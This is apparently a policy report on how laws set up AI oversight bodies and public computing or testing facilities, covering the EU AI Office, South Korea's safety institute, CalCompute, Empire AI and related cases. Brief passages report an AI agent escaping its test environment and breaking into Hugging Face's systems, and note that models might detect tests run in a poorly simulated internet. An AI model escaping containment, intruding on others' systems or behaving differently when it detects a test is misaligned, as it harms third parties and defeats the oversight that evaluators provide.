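The European Union and South Korea have already named an oversight body in their AI laws, as Britain promised to do, but both laws leave the government discretion over that body. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, strong powers over the developers of frontier models. The Commission can largely decide how to organize the office that uses those powers. South Korea's AI Basic Act names a safety institute but does not require the government to run one.

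### An office defined as a function

The Commission set up the AI Office on its own authority in January 2024, about five months before the adoption of the AI Act. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes the Office part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the department for digital policy, and subject to that department's annual plan. The department had to supply the officials from its own staff, and an existing digital program funded the Office's operations. According to the preamble, the Commission may revise the decision once the Act becomes law.

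The Act defines the Office as "the Commission's function" of implementing and supervising the rules, and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*). The Office is therefore not a separate legal body, and any power the Act appears to give it belongs to the Commission as a whole.

Enforcement follows the same design. National authorities supervise most AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The most capable of these models count as posing "systemic risk" and carry extra duties, including evaluation and risk assessment (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust this supervision to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation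 of the Commission" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). That qualification removes much of the protection, because if a future Commission moved the work to its department for industry, an objector would struggle to show that it had broken the law.

The powers themselves are much firmer. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint outside experts to help, and demand access to the model through a programming interface or its source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a company that withholds information, denies access or ignores an order can be fined up to €15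 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Britain's institute and CAISI have no comparable power.

The Act also provides for testing facilities. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to give technical and scientific advice to the Commission and national authorities, but it does not specify a laboratory, host or city. In September 2026 the Commission was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission can move these facilities without amending the Act.

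Changing some provisions takes more than an internal decision but less than a new law. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can change that figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the national governments) objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. The American draft on CAISI gave nobody a power like the Commission's.

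| Feature | Where it is fixed | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Host department | Commission decision | Commission alone |
| Head and internal units | Commission's own organization | Commission alone |
| Site of the testing facilities | Not fixed | Commission alone |
| Total budget | Yearly EU budget | Parliament and Council |
| Computing threshold for systemic risk | AI Act, Article 51 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
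| Exclusive supervision of general-purpose models | AI Act, Article 88 | New legislation |
| Information requests and model evaluations | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | New legislation |
| Maximum fines | AI Act, Article 101 | New legislation |
| Dates when duties begin | AI Act, Article 113 | New legislation |

Even abolishing the Office by name might be lawful, because the Commission would still have the function. This would cause some confusion because the Act's definition cites the 2024 decision, but developers would owe the same duties to the same institution.

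### Few staff for a large task

The Commission gained its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, but had very few people to use them. The responsible unit had 36 people according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and 37 according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which cites Politico and identifies the unit as A3, one of six in the AI Office. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the whole Office had about 145 staff and that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people.

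Two days before enforcement began, the Commission announced that it would add 38 people to the AI Office (AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)). If all of them joined unit A3, it would double in size but still have about half the staff it probably needs.

The unit also went without a permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, while Lucilla Sioli, who heads the whole Office, filled in. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a career in telecoms policy, but no direct experience in AI safety. Dagens PS blames the slow hiring largely on the EU's rigid pay scales. Although it has no statute behind it, Britain's institute found it easier to hire and so has a larger team than the EU's, at least for frontier models.

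In July 2026, legislators added a clause that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". The clause begins "Without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't guarantee any money, roughly like an American authorization without an appropriation. Parliament and the Council can still vote too little money the following year, and the clause contains no figure against which a court could judge them. The Office can't fund itself from fines for breaches by AI systems, because these go into the EU's general budget, but it can charge a company that broke the rules on AI systems for the cost of the investigation.

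### The first requests to developers

The powers took effect soon after an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

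The Commission sent its first requests for information within weeks. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, dates them to August 24 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of questions covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how developers monitor a model after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or held informal talks with the Office about compliance.

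The Commission did not name the recipients. They included Chinese companies, and officials were still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, but a poor answer can lead to an evaluation under Article 92. This gives even a small office some influence over how carefully companies respond. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

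The Act would probably not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld from Britain's institute in September, because its duties cover only developers that place a model on the EU market. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on that market before August 2, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026).

### Authorities that governments did not name

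The Act also required each of the 27 member states to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority by August 2, 2025. The first checks AI systems after they go on sale, and the second approves the private bodies that assess high-risk systems beforehand. Neither supervises frontier models, but the missed deadline is a good test of whether a law can create an oversight body by requiring another government to designate it.

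Marcelin reports that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries by March 2026. In June, artificialintelligenceact.eu counted nine countries that had designated both authorities, 12 that had partly done so, and six that had designated neither. In November, 15 months after the deadline, 16 governments were still late. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named no authority, and ten others had made only provisional decisions, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Politico.

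The Commission can take a government to court for failing to appoint an authority, but it cannot appoint one itself. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission asking it to begin formal proceedings. The Commission has criticized Estonia for its delay. Liisa Pakosta, the Estonian justice and digital affairs minister, replied that the best solution would be a central authority for the whole EU (ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*). She expects Estonia to decide early in the next parliament's term, and partly blames the wait on the EU's decision to amend its AI rules in the meantime.

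The delays also helped cause that amendment. The European Commission cited the late designation of national authorities, along with missing technical standards, as a reason to reopen the Act. The amendment postponed other deadlines for all countries, including those that had designated their authorities on time.

### Eight months to change a date

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It shows how long the EU takes to change a legislative duty when the change is urgent and its institutions broadly support it.

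Under the original Act, the rules for many high-risk AI systems would have applied from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on May 7, 2026. Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29. It appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes this timing as "the very last minute".

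The process therefore took about eight months, which is quick compared with Congress's work on CAISI. Companies still could not know until the summer whether the August rules would apply to them. The Commission could have moved the AI Office to another department in the same period with a single decision. An amendment that a large member state opposed would probably take longer, so the Omnibus is closer to a best case than to an average one.

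Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education now start on December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed tying the dates partly to when the technical standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which give companies more certainty but will require another amendment if the standards are late again. The enforcement date for general-purpose models did not change.

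Legislators also made other changes while amending the Act. They banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They lightened the duties of companies slightly too large to count as small businesses, and required firms to support the development of AI literacy among their staff rather than ensure it.

One of the Omnibus's larger changes benefits the machinery industry by taking machinery out of the main high-risk regime and leaving the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machine safety. The title of an earlier draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists amendments only to the AI Act and an aviation law, so the change to the machinery law probably came later in the negotiations. The Omnibus was the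 first formal amendment to the Act since its adoption, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes, so anyone who wanted a different change had a good reason to seek it then.

Such additions can be useful. The ban on sexual images responded to a problem that had grown since 2024, and it could not have been added if the law were closed to amendment. But a government that reopens a statute to correct one date risks having others rewrite parts it wanted to keep. Supporters of an oversight body therefore have a reason to leave small matters out of its founding act, since correcting any of them later could reopen the whole text.

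### New powers for the Office

The Commission used the reopening to expand its own Office. The Omnibus gives the Office exclusive supervision of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model or by a company in the same corporate group. This exclusive supervision also covers AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise several areas, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

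The Office can now enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms when it inspects systems under its supervision. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the Office, using the police if necessary. Where national law requires a warrant, a national judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is legal. The Office can also make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties to enforce an order. It must publish its decisions on fines and binding promises.

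The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through implementing acts, a type of executive rule. The Commission had proposed this change itself. The main code for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not, therefore remains a voluntary way of showing compliance.

The new inspection powers also cover only AI systems, not the models inside them. The Omnibus did not change the articles on models, which let the Office request documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, but not search premises. In principle, the Office could inspect OpenAI's European premises over a fault in ChatGPT, but not over a concern about an underlying model that other companies had built into their products. In practice, concerns about systems and models often overlap, because the main developers sell their own chatbots. A greater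 limit is that the Office may enter only premises in the EU, and the leading American companies develop most of their models in California.

### Should the Office be an independent agency?

During the negotiations over the Act, the European Parliament wanted a body closer to an agency. The talks reduced this to an office inside the Commission with its own budget line, according to hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), which relays reporting by the news site Euractiv.

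The first argument for an agency is that the Office's other duties can conflict with oversight. The 2024 decision also requires the Office to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI and to contribute to the EU's "competitiveness and the economic growth". A unit that finds a serious fault in a European developer's model would report to a department responsible for helping that developer succeed. Britain's Cabinet Office has the same conflict, but the British institute cannot fine anyone.

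Trade creates a second conflict, because the Commission negotiates with the United States for all 27 countries. After it announced €890 million in fines against Google in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". A commissioner deciding whether to recall an American model would have to consider the effect on tariffs, whereas an agency's director could, in theory, look only at the evidence. By October, critics including an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, were objecting to the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

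But an agency might not be able to take over the most important decisions. Since its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions can hand to other bodies. The European Medicines Agency, for example, assesses new drugs, but the Commission grants the marketing authorization. An AI agency would probably work similarly, testing models and recommending action while the Commission decided on fines and recalls. The agency would still be useful, because the Commission would find it harder to ignore a published finding from a body it did not control.

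An agency would also need a new regulation, and governments would compete to host it, as they have with earlier agencies. Most EU agencies follow the same staff rules as the Commission, so creating one would not by itself solve the problem of pay. Moving experienced testers just as enforcement begins could leave the EU with less capacity for a year or two. As a simpler first step, the Commission could remove the duty to promote competitiveness from the Office's tasks by revising its own decision.

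Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to report by August 2, 2028, on whether the Office has enough powers and resources and whether to upgrade it. The Commission will be evaluating part of itself and has an interest in keeping the Office's powers, but Parliament and the Council will receive the report and can draw their own conclusions.

### South Korea's permissive clause

South Korea's government opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public research body. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act the following month, and the act took effect in January 2026. The institute began with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The article cites the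 link to ETRI as one reason the institute was short of staff.

Article 12 of the Act permits, but does not require, the minister of science to operate an AI safety research institute. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the law as calling on the minister to "establish, designate, or operate" several bodies, which sounds more demanding than the Korean clause on the institute. The institute's listed functions are to analyze risks, study safety policy, develop evaluation methods and criteria, work on technology and standards, cooperate with other countries, and support the safety duties that the Act places on developers of the largest models.

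The Act names neither ETRI nor a location, so the minister could make the institute a separate body or move it to another host without asking the National Assembly. The minister could also stop operating it. The Korean clause is closest to "may designate" among the clauses compared earlier for an American center. That wording would give the office a legal basis without requiring that it exist.

Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the law gave the institute a legal foundation in January, which should help it when it requests a budget or signs agreements with foreign counterparts. Its work also matters more now that developers of the most powerful models have safety duties, because someone has to work out how to check compliance. But the law did not make the institute a regulator, and the science ministry carries out inspections and orders corrections.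 South Korea has therefore separated testing from enforcement, as the British committee recommends, although both remain under the same minister.

Administrative fines cannot exceed 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry has promised a one-year grace period before it imposes any, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A large developer could ignore a fine of that size, so the institute will probably still depend on companies' goodwill to see unreleased models.

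MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the ministry has already opened an early review of the Act and invited industry, academics and civil groups to propose changes. Supporters of the institute could ask that the Act require one and guarantee it a minimum budget, while companies that find the safety duties too heavy could ask for lighter ones.

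## Public computing and testing facilities written into law

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to set up testing facilities but does not say where. New York and California laws are more specific about where to put public compute, meaning computing facilities that the state pays for and opens to researchers or public bodies. New York law puts a state-owned AI computer at the University at Buffalo, and California law says a planned one should go to the University of California (UC) if possible.

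Most such facilities, including these two, are for research. Most universities cannot afford the computers that AI companies use, so they want the state to help. Neither law gives an oversight body a right to use the computer. But like them, a laboratory for testing frontier models would need an operator, a site and a yearly budget, and these cases show what happens when a law settles only some of these.

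### CalCompute, a plan without money

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also establishes a consortium to design a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute, but does not create the cluster itself. The consortium has 14 unpaid members and is part of the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency's secretary appoints four members from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as consumer advocates. The consortium must report by January 1, 2027, on the cluster's cost, possible funding, governance and users, and then dissolves.

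The act requires CalCompute to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", which probably rules out simply renting time from Amazon or Google. The location requirement is looser. The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to put CalCompute within the University of California "to the extent possible", but the act doesn't specify which of the university's ten campuses. If a national laboratory turned out to be more suitable, the consortium could recommend it after giving the university a fair try.

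The final subsection matters most because it delays all of this until the Legislature appropriates money for it. In California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the agency estimates that the consortium would cost $2.5 million, mostly for contractors, because the deadline left little time to hire staff. Running the cluster would cost the university another unknown but "potentially significant" amount. Legislators had passed a similar plan in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a stricter AI bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because of its rules for developers.

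Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, but there is no sign that the state has funded CalCompute. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) lists the requests before one budget hearing in April, and CalCompute is not among them. The governor requested one manager and $360,000 for the Department of Technology, which must review the law's definitions every year. The Government Operations Agency requested $4 million for an education program and about $3.6 million for a civil rights office. The final budget totaled $351.7 billion and mostly continued existing technology projects, according to StateScoop's *Digital identity, IT modernization and procurement feature in California's new budget* (2026). The CalCompute consortium would have cost about $7 of every $1 million in that budget.

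The UC CalCompute Coalition, a campaign group, has been collecting nominations for all 14 seats on the consortium, but nobody can fill them until the Legislature provides funding. The consortium will almost certainly miss its reporting deadline, which is less than a month away. This will not break the law, because the duty to report has not begun. If the Legislature provides funding in 2027, the section will take effect after its own deadline, and legislators will have to amend the date or accept a late report.

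A nonprofit that has also taken the name CalCompute is trying to write the report itself. It asked donors for $13,700, mostly to rent computing power. Its research may be useful to legislators, but its report cannot replace the one the act requires from the appointed consortium.

California's universities are building AI computing without waiting for SB 53. About 20 community college districts and university campuses already share it over the state's research fiber network, whose largest data center is at UC San Diego, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The community colleges want $21 million from the state next year to build a more independent system. Much of the demand is for cheaper chatbots that keep student data on campus, so the network is not a full substitute for a research cluster. It could still make CalCompute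 harder to justify to legislators, who may ask why the state needs both.

### How Buffalo got Empire AI

New York chose a site first and funded it in the same budget. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the Empire AI consortium in January 2024, the computing center was planned for somewhere upstate, and Buffalo was one candidate (Government Technology's *University of Buffalo May House New York's AI Consortium* (2024)). Later that month, she named the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), as the site (University at Buffalo's *UB ready to be the home for Gov. Hochul’s proposed $400 million* (2024)).

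Local legislators went to the campus in March to support the governor's choice of site. University at Buffalo's *WNY elected officials, UB leadership and tech leaders support Empire AI* (2024) quotes one of them, Jon Rivera, arguing that cheap hydroelectricity made Buffalo the best place in the state for the hardware. By late April, about three months after the governor named the site in a speech, it was in the budget bills.

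The resulting section of the Economic Development Law, as given in New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), requires a "state-owned research and computing facility" to be established at the university and run by a nonprofit corporation, the consortium. The builders must use a project labor agreement, which sets terms with the unions for the whole job. State agencies must help find a clean and reliable energy supply. The section doesn't list the consortium's members or specify any hardware.

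The founding members were SUNY, the City University of New York, Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Flatiron Institute, a private research center. Mount Sinai's medical school in Manhattan and two universities in Rochester joined in 2025 without an amendment to the section.

The section provides no funding either, but New York avoided California's position because Governor Hochul wanted the project and put it in her budget. The state committed $250 million in 2024, and SUNY promised another $25 million over ten years, according to the New York State Senate's *State Legislators Announce Major Investment In Artificial Intelligence At University At Buffalo* (2024). Hochul added $90 million the next year. With private gifts, the total passed $500 million, according to the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *$40 Million to Launch Empire AI Beta Supercomputer*.

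The permanent building has been the slowest part. The first machine, Alpha, went into an existing computing center on the university's downtown campus in October 2024, which the University at Buffalo (2024) described as 18 months ahead of schedule. Its successor, Beta, was running by August 2026. When Empire AI announced Beta, it said the permanent center was on schedule for 2026. But the groundbreaking, which Hochul attended, did not take place until November 2026 (WXXI News' *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB’s North Campus* (2026)), and the University at Buffalo (2026) now expects completion by the end of 2027.

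The University at Buffalo (2024) said that the budget language specified its North Campus for the new building, but the permanent section names only the university. That looser wording probably helped the consortium, which could start work downtown, several miles away, with no doubt that the law allowed it.

### Who gained and who objected

In autumn 2025 Hochul also announced $68 million in state money for the university's energy projects, most of it for the North Campus. University at Buffalo's *UB moves to decarbonize the North Campus* (2026) describes the first phase, in which two 30-inch water pipes will connect the Empire AI building to the campus cooling plant. The computer's waste heat will then warm other buildings.

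This is sensible engineering, but it will also make the site very hard to leave. If the consortium tried to move in 2035, the university would stand to lose a prestigious machine and part of its heating system, and its legislators would have a strong reason to resist. The other members gained access to a computer that none of them could easily have bought alone, but the building and most of the local jobs will be in Buffalo. From May 2027, *N.Y. Urban Development Corporation Act § 16-II* requires the state's development corporation to publish a yearly report on spending, jobs created and progress toward the institute's goals.

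The main objections were about energy. In City & State's *Hochul’s ambitious AI plans may threaten state’s climate goals* (2024), Mandy DeRoche of the environmental law group Earthjustice wanted the project to create its own clean power instead of diverting existing supplies. Anna Kelles, a state Assembly member, made a similar point about the hydropower that had helped Buffalo win the project, since electricity used for AI is not available for anything else. The law's energy clause would not settle the argument, because it sets no figure for emissions or electricity use.

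New Yorkers have become warier of data centers since then. In June 2026 state legislators approved a bill for a one-year pause on very large ones, Newsday reported. Buffalo mayor Sean Ryan, who helped announce the Empire AI money as a state senator, supports a bill on responsible data center development and wants to understand the effects on the grid, water and utility bills first, according to WKBW. These worries are mostly about commercial projects far larger than Empire AI's building, which will reach at most 15 megawatts and has a construction budget of $74.5 million (Buffalo Rising's *Gilbane Invites Local Contractors to Empire AI Opportunities & Awareness Session*). Still, a governor would probably find it harder to secure a site today than Hochul did in 2024.

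### A national resource with no single site

The federal government's National AI Research Resource, by contrast, has no central computer. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for computing time, data or models, and the program matches them with a provider. It has supported more than 800 projects with help from more than 25 companies, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

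Public supercomputers and commercial clouds both provide some of the capacity. Biz New Orleans' *National Science Foundation Expands Access to the Cloud* describes CloudBank 2.0, a $20 million program that gives researchers access to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia systems. It aims to support about 500 projects a year for five years, or roughly $8,000 per project, which is enough to run experiments on an existing model but far too little to train a frontier one.

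The House science committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 for a bill that would write the resource into law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told colleagues that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call. A bipartisan group of senators has its own version. Neither bill has become law, so the program still depends on yearly appropriations and on the NSF's willingness to continue it.

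A single site would make little sense for this kind of program because its users need different machines for different work, and the companies and universities that contribute capacity already have their own buildings. A shared network can add a new provider when an old computer is retired. It is probably easier politically too, because it offers something to universities almost everywhere, while a bill that named one laboratory would please one state's delegation and disappoint the others that had wanted it. That may help explain the unanimous vote, although a bill that provides no money by itself is also easy to support.

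The weakness of this design is that the program can shrink without anyone closing it. Abandoning a half-finished building embarrasses a government. If Congress instead halved the money for shared computing, some researchers would have their applications rejected and others would get less computing time, but no town would lose its laboratory.

On September 1, 2026, the NSF gave the job of running the network to a new operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego with its counterpart at the University of Texas at Austin. The San Diego center also leads CloudBank and hosts the largest data center in California's shared network. It has become a national center for public AI computing, but no statute names it, and the NSF could later give the work to another university without asking Congress.

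### Edinburgh's supercomputer, canceled and revived

A government can quickly drop a facility that has no statute behind it, as Britain's did in 2024. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of the country's first exascale computer, an £800 million machine, approximately, that could do a billion billion calculations a second. Labour took office in July 2024 and canceled the project within a month, along with £500 million for other AI computing, saying its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building. In June 2025 ministers changed their minds and promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in the same city.

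Parliament never had to vote on the site. An act naming Edinburgh would have forced ministers to defend the cancellation in the Commons, which might have delayed it. But the act would not have supplied the £800 million, and Labour could have used its large majority to repeal it. Without an act, ministers could revive the project as easily as they had canceled it. They returned to Edinburgh because it still had the building, the power supply and a staff with decades of experience in running large computers, which protected the site better than a clause like California's would have.

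The cancellation mattered more to scientists than to the AI Security Institute, because the previous government had promised the institute priority access to another public supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, and Labour went ahead with that project.

### Proposals for testing facilities

Two congressional proposals deal with testing more directly. The Future of AI Innovation Act, the Senate bill that would keep CAISI at NIST, includes a program of testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out a system. NIST, the NSF and the Department of Energy would coordinate the testbeds and use the department's national laboratories to evaluate the "capabilities and limitations" of AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The House draft of June 2026 included a similar program open to private laboratories, FedScoop reported.

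The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and the bill lets officials choose among them. Officials could run tests of nuclear weapons knowledge at one and large computing experiments at another. CAISI's staff could use both without moving their office. The testbeds would depend on the same voluntary agreements with developers that CAISI depends on now.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington State, wants to make testing compulsory. Under the framework she released in October, AI companies would need a federal charter, as national banks do, and would have to renew it every ten years. Developers of high-risk systems would have to test them in isolated government facilities, show that they are safe, and get federal approval before release. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would manage the testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila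 Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework is an outline, not yet a bill, and doesn't define "AI company".

Isolating the facilities from the internet would prevent models from reaching other organizations' systems, as models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have done from test environments. But some dangerous abilities only appear when a model can browse, download tools and attack real software, so testers would have to build a convincing copy of the internet inside the facility. A poor copy would make it easier for a model to detect the test.

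Jayapal's plan would also make releases across the industry depend on the capacity of government facilities. If every high-risk system had to pass through them, a shortage of secure rooms would delay releases just as a shortage of testers would. The charter fees could at least pay for more rooms, so the government wouldn't have to wait for appropriations.

The laws and proposals settle quite different things.

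| Facility | Operator | Place | Money | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | Consortium to recommend | University of California, if possible | Section waits for an appropriation | Not begun |
| Empire AI | Nonprofit consortium | University at Buffalo | State budget and gifts | Second machine running, building due in 2027 |
| National AI Research Resource | NSF | No single site | Yearly appropriations and company contributions | Pilot running, bill pending |
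| National laboratory testbeds | NIST, NSF and Energy Department | National laboratories, none named | Would need appropriations | Bill pending |
| Jayapal's testing facilities | New federal authority | Not named | Charter fees | Outline only |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | No statute | Ministers' choice | Ministers' spending plans | Revived in 2025 |

### What an evaluation site needs

Power supply is the usual reason for choosing a site such as Buffalo, but it matters less for testing than for training. A frontier model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, would need two terabytes of memory. One rack of the Nvidia system that Empire AI chose for Beta has 72 chips with about 13 terabytes of memory in total, so it could hold the model and leave plenty of memory for running it. Each rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, and the 15 megawatts planned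 for Buffalo would power about 125 of them. An evaluator would need more than one rack to run thousands of agents at once, or to retrain a model and test whether its safeguards can be removed, but it would rarely need a site with its own power station.

Many tests don't need a government computer, because the evaluator can send questions to a model that stays on the developer's machines. The developer may prefer this because nobody can steal the model from a government building if it was never there. But the developer may be able to see the questions. If the tests are classified, or if the evaluator wants to keep the developer from training its next model to pass them, the model has to run on the evaluator's computers.

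The best argument for using an existing national laboratory is that it is already set up for classified testing, which requires rooms approved by security officials, computers cut off from outside networks, and staff with clearances. A new office could need years to assemble all three. The laboratories also employ people who can judge a model's answers. If a model explains how to build part of a nuclear weapon, only someone who knows the secret design information can tell whether the explanation would work, and that person cannot take the documents to an ordinary office to check.

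The case for housing staff and computer together is weaker when the tests are not secret. Testers can use a distant computer over a network, so the machine can be where electricity is cheap while they work in London or Washington, where the institutes already recruit. A law requiring staff to work beside the machine would bring little benefit, and the evaluator might lose some of its best people.

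Hardware also becomes outdated much faster than laws do. Beta trains models 11 times as fast as Alpha, which was less than two years old when Beta came online. A building can house several generations of machines, but each generation of AI chips has packed more power into a rack, and a room designed for air cooling may not be able to cool the next generation. An evaluator required by statute to use such a room would be limited to older machines. The Senate's testbed bill avoids this by specifying a type of host and letting officials choose the laboratory.

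Renting gives an evaluator even more freedom, because it can switch to newer chips when a contract ends. Alternatives to the largest cloud providers are also starting to appear. In October 2026 a new company, National Compute, planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to the US government's AI program for science. The company pools capacity from several providers and charges users only for what they use, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian account of a Politico story.

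But renting poses a problem for evaluators that most researchers don't face, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power and also develop AI models. Another developer might refuse to let the government load its unreleased model onto a competitor's machines, however good the contract. Antena 3 reports that large providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI laboratories, so an evaluator with 30 days to finish a review might also not find enough capacity in time. An evaluator would be safer owning a few secure racks for the most sensitive work and renting the rest.

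### Which facilities could serve oversight

The national laboratories are the strongest candidates, since they already have secure rooms and specialists. Jayapal's facilities would be purpose-built, but so far they are only an outline.

The research computers could help in a more limited way. They can run models that anyone can download, such as the DeepSeek models that CAISI compared with American ones, and independent academics could use the computers to check a government's or a company's findings. They cannot run OpenAI's or Anthropic's unreleased models unless the company provides them, and no law on these facilities requires that. A University of California spokesperson, defending the university's contract with OpenAI, told CalMatters that the company's models are more advanced than the downloadable ones. These computers are therefore least likely to have the models that most worry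 governments.

New York has come closest to linking its computer with safety work. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced a center at Binghamton University for research on the safety, security and transparency of AI models. Her office's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* puts the center's funding at $55 million, including $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, who also chairs Empire AI's board. The center's researchers will be able to use Empire AI's machines. They will have no power to inspect developers, but they could develop better tests for officials who have that power.

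CalCompute might have had a similar role. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill described the cluster as a way to support "AI research and safety testing". The enacted section mentions research and wider access to computing but not testing. It lets the consortium recommend who may use the cluster, so if the Legislature funds the consortium's meetings, members could still propose a share for safety testers.

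## Yucca Mountain, a facility whose site was named by Congress

In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the desert northwest of Las Vegas, the only place where the US government may plan a permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel. That law is still in force, but Congress has provided no new money to develop the site since fiscal 2010. The government has spent about $7.5 billion on the project and has never put any waste there.

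The fuel therefore stays where power companies used it. They held about 99,000 metric tons in May 2026 and add about 2,200 tons a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). A House committee memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026) lists 75 storage sites in 33 states, with no working reactor left at about a quarter of the sites.

### A comparison that Congress cut short

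The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to compare several sites on scientific grounds and select two, rather than naming a site itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses reactors, would decide whether the department could build. Power companies would pay a fee on nuclear electricity, and in return the department would begin taking their spent fuel by January 31, 1998. The governor of a chosen state could object, but Congress could override the objection.

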